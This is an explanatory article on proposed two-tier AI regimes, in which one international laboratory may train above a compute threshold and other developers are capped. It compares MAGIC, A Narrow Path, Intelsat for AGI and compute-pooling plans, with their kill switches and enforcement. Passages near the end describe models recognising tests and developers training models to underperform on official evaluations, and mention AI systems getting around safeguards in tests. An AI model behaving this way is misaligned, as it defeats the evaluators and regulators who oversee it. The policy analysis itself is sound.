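# Two-tier AI regimes: one international frontier laboratory above a threshold, capped national developers below it

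## What a two-tier AI regime is

A two-tier AI regime is an arrangement between states under which one joint laboratory may develop artificial intelligence above a certain threshold, usually an amount of computing power, while every other developer must stay below it. Several states own or oversee the joint laboratory. The capped developers, which are companies and national programmes, may compete with one another, sell their products and choose their own research within that limit. No such regime exists, and the idea comes from proposals by researchers and campaigners, most of them published since 2023.

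Supporters of a two-tier regime fear a race in which several developers are at about the same level and any one that stops to check a system for danger risks losing its place. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations by a group of forecasters, starts from the expectation that the winner of such a race would have only a small lead and would not slow down unilaterally. One remedy is to put a single project far ahead. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that such a project could take its time over safety, and that small rivals could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

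A complete monopoly has its own drawbacks. The research organisation Forethought defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the risks of centralising AGI development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. Racing does not reliably prevent that concentration either. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI sees one company shutting out all others as a possible outcome. A complete halt would stop the race but forgo the medical, scientific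 and commercial uses of better AI.

A two-tier regime limits the monopoly to the most dangerous part of the field and leaves competition everywhere else. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on where the threshold is set. If it is very low, national developers have little worth competing over, and if it is very high, they continue to race below it.

### Four conditions

An arrangement counts as a two-tier regime if it meets four conditions:

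1. One joint body has the exclusive right to work above a threshold.
2. Others may compete below the threshold.
3. Somebody has the authority to move the threshold.
4. Somebody enforces it.

Some proposals limit the joint laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found some that add a higher threshold above which all development stops, including the joint laboratory's. Developers competing below the lower threshold can also face rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes the plainest example of an exclusive laboratory, would subject the larger projects below its prohibition threshold to reporting and regular audits.

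The definition includes the authority to move the threshold because methods improve. A treaty with a fixed threshold would create two tiers when it was signed, but they might not exist five years later. Member states can enforce the threshold instead of the joint laboratory. Under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, they would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the limit and would control the supply of advanced chips.

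### What it is not

A total monopoly fails the second condition because the one developer has no competitors at any level. A licensing system fails the first because it allows several developers to work at the frontier at once. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, for example, a developer that crosses a compute threshold must submit its models, security and management to audit, and a network of government AI safety institutes can order a pause. Any developer that satisfies the auditors may continue.

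*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is harder to classify. It combines national risk assessments and pre-approvals with an international agency to monitor them, and it would deny advanced chips to states whose rules the agency has not certified. It also suggests that a joint project of the United States and its allies could carry out the frontier training runs. The scheme would be a two-tier regime only if regulators refused licences to everyone else, rather than making the project one licence-holder among several.

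Some plans have a cap but exempt no laboratory. Under Plan A, the central policy of *AI 2040*, existing companies would train their models below a capability limit that the United States and China raise together (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

The phrase "CERN for AI" causes more confusion than any of these, because people use it for different things. CERN is a European physics laboratory founded in 1954. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes its main function as providing equipment that is too expensive for any single country and that its member states pay for jointly. CERN has no legal monopoly, since no treaty forbids a country from building its own particle accelerator. Brundage notes that the label doesn't specify how far the AI version would consolidate development and how far it would complement companies that continue as before. Only a project that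 consolidates development can form the upper tier of a two-tier regime.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed consolidating all frontier training runs in one facility, with a separate agency to monitor everyone else. Chatham House describes a much more modest public institute for safety research, which would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for access to them. In European politics, "CERN for AI" tends to mean a public developer. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for one, which would gather researchers and money to build AI that people can trust, partly to address Europe's weakness in technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a partnership of "bridge powers" that want more independence and more say over how the world governs AI. Such a partnership would not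 require American companies to stop any of their work.

Two proposals are borderline cases. An essay in Lawfare calls for the United States and China to run the world's best AI laboratory together, rather than rely on arms-control limits, which it argues are much harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. This is joint development without a second tier, because a laboratory can be the best without a cap on others. In Brundage's own plan, a coalition of companies and countries grows until it leads the field, with more computing power, more engineering talent and better-protected models than outside projects. That could have the effect of two tiers, but only while the coalition stays ahead, whereas a legal cap binds even a rival able to catch up.

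### A regime that grants exceptions

The definition is harder to apply when the joint body can let others train models above the threshold, as in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, a design named after the international satellite organisation. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The draft treaty in the appendix, however, allows a member to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

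A regime that lets companies train above the threshold with permission could be two-tier or a form of licensing, depending on what the permission can cover. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that banning all large training runs outside the international project would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. The project's monopoly should therefore cover only runs that are both above the compute threshold and aimed at automating AI research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic work. A company could then train a very large model for forecasting or policy analysis, but no approval would allow it to train one to replace its own researchers.

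On that reading, the first condition holds because some work is still reserved for the joint laboratory. The threshold has two parts, an amount of compute and a type of capability. If there were no limit on what the joint body could approve, the arrangement would be a licensing system, and an awkward one, because the licensing authority would also compete with the firms it licenses.

The exception makes compliance harder to verify, though, because inspectors can count arithmetic operations but must judge whether a model "meaningfully" automates research. Forethought also concedes that outsiders might adapt a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training. It replies that runs of this size are so expensive that inspectors would need to watch only a handful of firms. They could therefore supervise each one closely, by testing models repeatedly during training or even placing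 international supervisors on a company's staff. This argument is plausible while the threshold is high, but it weakens as more developers can afford to reach that threshold.

### Compute, methods and weights

A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training finds useful values for the weights. Computers run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Because the weights are, as Brundage puts it, "just a list of numbers", a thief who copies them gets the model without paying for the training.

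Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 10¹² active weights and 10¹³ tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a larger budget a developer can increase both N and D, and in past experience the model's errors have then fallen in a fairly regular way. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. They are the main reason why proposals use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and Scholefield and colleagues record the objection that they are patterns in past results and guarantee nothing about the next model. There is a practical reason too. Chips are physical objects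 from a small number of suppliers, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that they are easier to detect and monitor than data or ideas.

A threshold on training compute alone does not limit how much compute a developer uses for inference. A developer can use more inference compute by, for instance, letting a model reason at length before it answers. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), thinks the adoption of this technique has probably sped up general progress in AI.

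Methods change as well. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. To keep track of it, analysts speak of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

with efficiency set at 1 in some base year. If methods later become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP does what 10²⁶ would have done in the base year. The law sees the same number and the model is a good deal more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and their answer is to lower the threshold over time.

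As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have stronger unreleased models. The best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. Nobody has the kind of lead that Brundage has in mind. AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the leading companies' research, which is the capability that Forethought would reserve for the joint laboratory.

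### The lead and the ceiling

Two easily confused quantities describe how well such a regime is working. The lead is how far the joint laboratory's best system is ahead of the best system of any capped developer, and a long lead gives the laboratory time to be careful. The ceiling is the most capable system that a capped developer can lawfully build at a given time. Keeping it low prevents everyone other than the joint laboratory from having dangerous systems.

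With effective compute as a rough measure of capability, and capped developers who build right up to the threshold, both are simple to write down:

ceiling = threshold × efficiency of the capped developers' methods

lead = the joint laboratory's effective compute ÷ ceiling

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the joint laboratory trains with 10²⁷, and everyone uses the same methods at an efficiency of 1. The laboratory's lead is a factor of 100. If everyone's methods become ten times as efficient, the lead stays at 100, but the ceiling on capped developers rises tenfold, to the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year. Tracking only the lead would miss this change. If a model becomes able to help design a biological weapon at the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, every capped developer may now lawfully build such a model.

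Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would restore the previous ceiling. It would also increase the lead to a factor of 1,000 if the joint laboratory kept training at its old scale, and some would object to that. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists among Plan A's principles that several companies in several countries should reach comparable levels, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.

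The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. If the joint laboratory alone discovers the tenfold improvement and keeps it secret, its lead grows from 100 to 1,000 and the ceiling stays the same. If the secret then leaks, the lead falls back to 100 and the ceiling rises tenfold, even though no capped developer has broken a compute rule.

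## Proposals for an exclusive international laboratory

Plans for a joint laboratory differ on whether to set a low ceiling for other developers or give the laboratory a long lead. Hausenloy and colleagues want the low ceiling, and would let their laboratory start with systems no more capable than existing ones. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the Intelsat plan for Forethought, wants the long lead, and would have governments pay for much larger training runs to get it. The thresholds in the two plans differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because of this disagreement and partly because commercial training runs grew greatly between 2023 and 2026.

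### The island and MAGIC

The idea is a few months older than the first of these plans. In an April 2023 Financial Times essay, the British investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce, described a thought experiment in which the riskiest research would be confined to a secure "island". Experts there, cut off from outside networks, would work on what Hogarth called God-like AI. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the researchers had proved them safe. Hogarth did not list members or specify a threshold.

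MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that October, has both. Any country could join by signing a treaty. Its proposers expect powerful states such as the United States and China to champion the project with a first coalition, but they want early, credible promises that all other countries may join, since a worldwide ban would fail if many stayed outside. They concede that openness conflicts with security, so they propose that many countries observe the ban and only a few take part in the most advanced research. A small member would share in the benefits and have some influence, but its own scientists would probably not work with the most capable models.

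The laboratory would be among the most secure sites in the world. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, its scientists would see only their own part of the work, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would keep former staff out of similar projects. The proposed location is somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. An alternative is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because several groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one, though more sites would be harder to guard.

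MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, rather than with an enormous training run. They would try to rebuild these models so that people could understand and limit what they do. If they could prove the rebuilt models safe, they would move slowly to more capable ones. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, each made for a particular scientific problem. MAGIC could give these tools to all its members at almost no cost.

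Such caution is possible only if the ban works. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax" because they are likely to be less capable and less attractive to buyers, so the unsafe ones would win in open competition. They also accept that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. For some years, then, MAGIC might have no lead over models that companies had already built, and the protection would come from preventing those companies from building more capable ones.

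The MAGIC proposal suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone outside MAGIC. It describes narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, as free to flourish, but the limit applies regardless of a system's purpose, so a weather model above it would be as illegal as a chatbot. In practice, most narrow AI would be free because it falls below the limit. Outside researchers could continue to study safety, and in some versions of the plan MAGIC would give them remote access to computing power and monitor how they used it.

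The authors think that governments would need little new domestic administration to enforce the ban, because cloud companies already record the size of training runs for business reasons. That works for developers who rent their computers, but a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to refuse it, so enforcement there depends more on controlling chips. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The authors cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model. They expect this number to grow, and they leave aside whether governments could agree to the ban.

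### A middle band for companies

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), the companion paper to MAGIC, deals more fully with the companies just below the limit. It keeps the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC and adds a lower "danger threshold". Developers may work as they please below the danger threshold, but a company between the two thresholds must give a regulator affirmative evidence that its system is safe. Miotti and Akash Wasil first published the paper in 2023 for the governments due to attend the UK's AI Safety Summit that November.

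The requirement was a reply to responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which some AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back if they find any. Miotti objects that under these policies a model counts as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, whereas in the nuclear industry the operator must show a reactor is safe. For AI, the evidence might include a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or proof that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

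Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to supply affirmative evidence of this kind. A regulator that applied the test strictly would therefore have to refuse every developer in the middle band, which would make the danger threshold the real cap. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence instead, it would be running an ordinary licensing system, with the joint laboratory above it. The same treaty could produce either result, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to invest.

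MAGIC also has more power in this version than in the original plan, where member states handle more of the enforcement themselves. It would set, update and enforce the moratorium threshold, and certify the regulators who police the middle band. The laboratory doing the most advanced research in the world would therefore also decide how close anyone else could come to it. MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti calls a "kill switch", a system of monitoring, alarms and legal powers that would let governments stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold drills, for which Miotti's examples include having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

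Miotti also drafted a treaty that is narrower than the policy paper. The abstract of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute, emergency response plans, and negotiations to set up an agency to enforce the treaty. A commenter on the forum thread *International treaty for global compute caps* noted that the text does not mention MAGIC or exempt it. States that signed this draft would accept the cap without creating the laboratory, so they would halt development above the threshold instead of setting up a two-tier regime.

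### A Narrow Path and GUARD

In October 2024, Miotti's organisation, the campaign group ControlAI, published a longer plan in three phases called A Narrow Path. Countries would first pass national laws intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to keep those laws in force despite rivalry between states. Only then would they develop the science needed to build very powerful AI that people can control.

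The national laws rely on licences. A policy brief by ControlAI describes a regulator that licenses developers above certain amounts of compute. An AI Safety Board would decide which thresholds and capabilities require a licence, and could order a developer to shut down a model or an application. A group of scientists would advise the board.

One proposed rule would forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems, which goes further than any compute limit. ControlAI narrowed this to "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation rather than code written by a person. But training is a form of optimisation, so the category includes almost every useful language model. Enforced literally, the rule would stop the leading companies from using models in their own research, as they increasingly do.

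The joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), belongs to the second phase. It would bring advanced research together in one international project without competitors. The 20-year prohibition on superintelligence applies to everyone, including GUARD, so the range of capabilities it could work on would have an upper limit as well as a lower one. MAGIC has no such upper limit, so its researchers could in principle continue to any level of capability, provided they had the evidence of safety.

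The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, sets out a similar arrangement more explicitly, with four levels of risk:

- Low-risk AI needs no internationally coordinated rules.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common safety standards.
- Very high-risk AI is legal only inside an international joint laboratory.
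- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures.

CIGI would separate the functions that Miotti gives to MAGIC. A political council would take the main decisions, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and the laboratory would do research. This would remove the laboratory's power over its competitors. But a system based on risk needs someone to judge each model's risk level, ideally before training. CIGI has also published a paper on the laboratory's design, which, according to PYMNTS, is modelled on biosafety level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses.

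### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan starts with a small group of allies. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China is more likely to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy in.

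A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy, as MacAskill acknowledges. The case for a coalition is that it is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and could not be deadlocked in the Security Council. But China would be less likely to join, which could lead to the race that a joint laboratory is supposed to prevent.

Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that respect the threshold, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but would have no vote.

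Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement matters because the United States might be able to meet the first alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their voteless shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. Only the other founders could then block a major decision, by refusing to agree to it, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for their agreement.

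MacAskill would supplement voting with shared control of the project's hardware and model weights. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in all the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. These measures are meant in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. They would do less to limit American access to the project's technical knowledge, since the possible contractors MacAskill names, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned.

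The use of contractors makes this joint laboratory quite different from MAGIC. Governments would finance and oversee the work and own the resulting models, but an existing company would do the training. A contractor that also sold its own models below the threshold would have an advantage over every other capped developer, because some of its staff would have done work that was illegal elsewhere.

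The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out, giving it a lead of the same factor over rivals who used the same methods and trained at the scale they would have reached anyway. MacAskill wants to start fairly soon, because if past trends continue, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would struggle to pay for one ten times as large. Spending on this scale would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for a developer far enough ahead to pause when it needed to. This trade conflicts with the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, whose laboratory would be instructed to build safely rather than quickly.

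Under MacAskill's proposal, the project's members, rather than a separate inspectorate, would deal with countries that train above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. The members would vote on whether a country was still "in good standing", and a country that was not would lose its share of the profits and all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be provisional, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

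MacAskill introduces the note as "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications and has no current plan to continue the research. He expects the specifics to be wrong, but includes them so that others have something definite to criticize.

### Pooling the computers

A 2026 proposal would put computing power under joint control. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few monitored sites, probably beginning with existing data centres. Only facilities under its supervision could do AI research above a compute threshold. Its governance would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, in which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common executive that could make decisions quickly.

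The other designs mostly regulate training. This organisation would also hold the machines that run finished models, and states would use its AI on those machines for approved purposes. This would cover inference, which a training threshold leaves unregulated, but it would leave capped developers very little. Small-scale work would still be legal, but a company running a large service would depend on the organisation for its computers. States would regain some of this capacity only as the situation became more stable.

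Both the organisation and its member states could enforce the rules. The organisation could cut a state off from its models and then from computing power. Roughly 30 per cent of the members could switch off computers remotely, even against the organisation's wishes. This low threshold would make it hard for a few powerful states to protect a dangerous project, but it would also let a determined minority shut down a safe one. In an extreme case a single state could bomb a data centre, and the plan would locate the sites far from cities to make this less deadly. The leading AI states seem very unlikely to hand over their data centres on these terms unless they were already very frightened.

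### The designs compared

| Design | Who is in the joint laboratory | What only it may do | What stays open to others | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country that signs, with few in the most advanced research | Train above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training below that, with audits of larger projects | Member states, through cloud companies and chip controls |
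| MAGIC with a middle band, Miotti | Any country that signs | Train above 10²⁴ FLOP | Free work below the danger threshold, and work above it with evidence of safety | MAGIC and the regulators it certifies |
| A Narrow Path | Countries in the international system | Advanced research without competitors, short of superintelligence | Licensed development | National regulators, with international oversight |
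| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Parties to the convention | Develop and run very high-risk AI | Low-risk AI freely, higher-risk AI with a licence | An international agency |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Nine founders, and others who buy in | Train above 10²⁷ FLOP to automate AI research | Training below that, and other large runs with permission | Members, by exclusion from AI trade |
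| International Organization Controlling Compute Resources | Member states | Supervise all research above a compute threshold and hold most frontier compute | Small-scale work, and approved uses of its models | The organisation and its members, with off-switches |

### How far governments had gone by December 2026

Miotti hoped that one major country would impose a national compute cap immediately and that most of the leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit. Neither happened. Governments began to speak much more seriously about controlling frontier AI in 2026, but they asked only for testing and oversight.

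President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The leaders who signed it were reacting to AI systems that had got around the safeguards in their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. They want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Such an institution would inspect laboratories run by others, and the demands do not include giving it its own laboratory or reserving any training for it.

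Support grew quickly. At the launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. By 25 September, support had reached 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China had not joined. Every design in the table would be much weaker without the United States, and Intelsat for AGI could not exist without it.

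The United States was absent, and President Trump also rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly that same week, as Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, which also fall short of a joint laboratory. Aguirre's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had proposed a single facility for frontier training in 2024. Yet even it responded to the week's speeches by asking each country for licensing, legal liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, a programme that a government can begin without waiting for a treaty.

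Some smaller countries have shown interest in building AI together. Canada and Finland agreed in April 2026 to explore collaboration on frontier models, according to the AI Governance Tracker. In a memo presented in August, AMC Insights (2026) urges mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data in a "bridge-power" partnership. The partnership would not cap anyone else's AI development.

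## What the threshold measures and where it is set

An ideal threshold would track how dangerous an AI system is, and inspectors could check it before anyone built the system. No known quantity meets both requirements. Inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations in advance, but these are only loosely connected with danger. Testing a finished model gives a better idea of what it can do, but only after the developer has it.

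### Training compute

Most designs for a joint laboratory define the threshold by training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for this choice. Every advanced model needs a lot of compute, and the amount can be measured objectively. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a limit on them does not affect universities or small companies.

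Large runs need a lot of hardware, too:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

If a modern chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips takes about 14 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 19 months to reach 10²⁷. An inspector who knows how many chips are in a building can therefore work out the largest run possible there in a given time.

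It is harder to predict what the resulting model will be able to do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests mark each answer as right or wrong. Even if they are right, the jumps still matter to a regulator who worries about a model designing a pathogen, because that regulator also cares mainly about whether the design works.

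Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing and AI, raises three further objections in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the total number of operations was a reasonable guide to capability. It has become a worse guide as developers have found other uses for their chips.

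One objection is that some operations add much more capability than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, which it was probably based on. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered. Even so, a regulator measuring only total FLOP would have rated the two models as nearly identical.

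Epoch AI also objects that the usual count leaves out much of the compute that goes into a model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and most rules count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Developers also use compute to generate artificial training data and to build reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial data, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, did not.

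The remaining objection is that the training total leaves out improvements made after training. A model with a web browser, a coding environment and more computing time for each answer can do things that the model alone cannot. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming by connecting it to tools.

Epoch AI predicted that reasoning training could soon use most of the compute, and this seems to have happened. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning now uses more compute on balance than pre-training. The developers of one recent model, Beam, pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four. At the chip speed assumed above, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement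 learning. By these rough estimates, under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Beam would be legal if regulators counted only pre-training and illegal if they counted both stages. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, there was no agreed standard for counting compute, and most published estimates covered only the final pre-training run.

A treaty could fix the definition of the compute threshold, and its parties could lower the number as methods improved. Epoch AI doubts that lowering it would be enough, because nobody understands well how the newer kinds of training contribute to capability or how they interact. It still thinks compute is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, since the most capable ones will probably still come from the largest compute budgets. Existing law uses compute this way, as in the AI Act, where 10²⁵ FLOP triggers additional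 duties rather than a ban.

A two-tier regime would rely much more heavily on the same number. A model just above the threshold would be illegal, and in the simplest designs a model just below it would get no further examination. Errors would therefore determine whether a model is legal, whereas in an ordinary review a regulator could correct them at the next stage.

### Clusters and inference

A limit on the size of a chip cluster avoids the argument about what counts as training. Inspectors can see a data centre and its power supply long before any model is trained there. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of this kind for clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second.

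A cap on cluster size limits only how fast a developer can train a model. A developer with a tenth of the chips can complete the same training run by taking ten times as long, and one with several permitted sites might divide a run between them. The cap also affects companies that train no models, since they may use the same kinds of chips to run models for customers. A cap low enough to stop a violator who is willing to train slowly would close many ordinary services.

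Unlike both of these measures, inference compute captures the extra capability that comes from longer reasoning or from many copies working together. Total inference compute, however, mostly reflects how widely a system is used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a single request takes far less compute than training, while a widely used service can eventually use several orders of magnitude more. A cooking assistant with hundreds of millions of users could therefore exceed a limit on total inference, while a small group running one dangerous agent might never approach it.

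A limit on how fast any one system may compute is better targeted, but it needs a rule for deciding when a thousand copies that exchange messages count as one system, and it does not prevent a developer from building a dangerous model. It could restrict what someone does with a stolen or secretly trained model if inspectors know where the chips are.

Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference, which is becoming difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Monitoring under the treaty begins by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. But much of the computation in reinforcement learning consists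 of running the model to produce attempts at problems, so from the outside such a training run could look much like a busy commercial service.

### Tests of capability

Governments could define the threshold by what a system can do, such as carry out a cyberattack alone or replace an AI researcher. This definition comes closest to what worries them, and it would cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to build. It would also permit a very large model that was good only at forecasting the weather.

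The main difficulty is that a system must exist before anyone can test it. A capped developer that fails the test already has the forbidden model, and a thief or a determined government could copy the weights before inspectors had them deleted. Testing at intervals during training reduces this risk, but a model can gain a lot of ability late in the process, from reinforcement learning or from tools that nobody thought to connect during the test.

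Test results are also becoming less trustworthy because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use. A cap would give developers a reason to encourage this. Evaluators normally worry that companies have trained on the test questions to raise their scores, but a capped developer would want a score just low enough to be legal, and could train its model to do badly on anything that resembles an official test. Inspectors would need access to the weights and enough time to try to draw out hidden abilities, and even then, failing to find an ability would not prove that the model lacked it.

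### Perplexity as a yardstick

The leading companies took up the question of measurement in late 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) says this amounts to having no limits.

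OpenAI's proposal covers all the leading developers and does not set up a joint laboratory, but a two-tier regime could use the same measure, perplexity, for its lower tier. OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended perplexity eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI's various techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts.

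A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. To find its perplexity, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the text has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as somebody choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of n words the formula is

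perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the pretraining loss. Lower is better.

Perplexity has an important advantage over compute: it falls when a developer gets a better predictor from the same number of operations, while the compute figure doesn't change. This matters a great deal now because loss is falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. They calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Developers can also forecast the loss before a run. Because perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, inspectors could stop a model while it was still a raw predictor of text.

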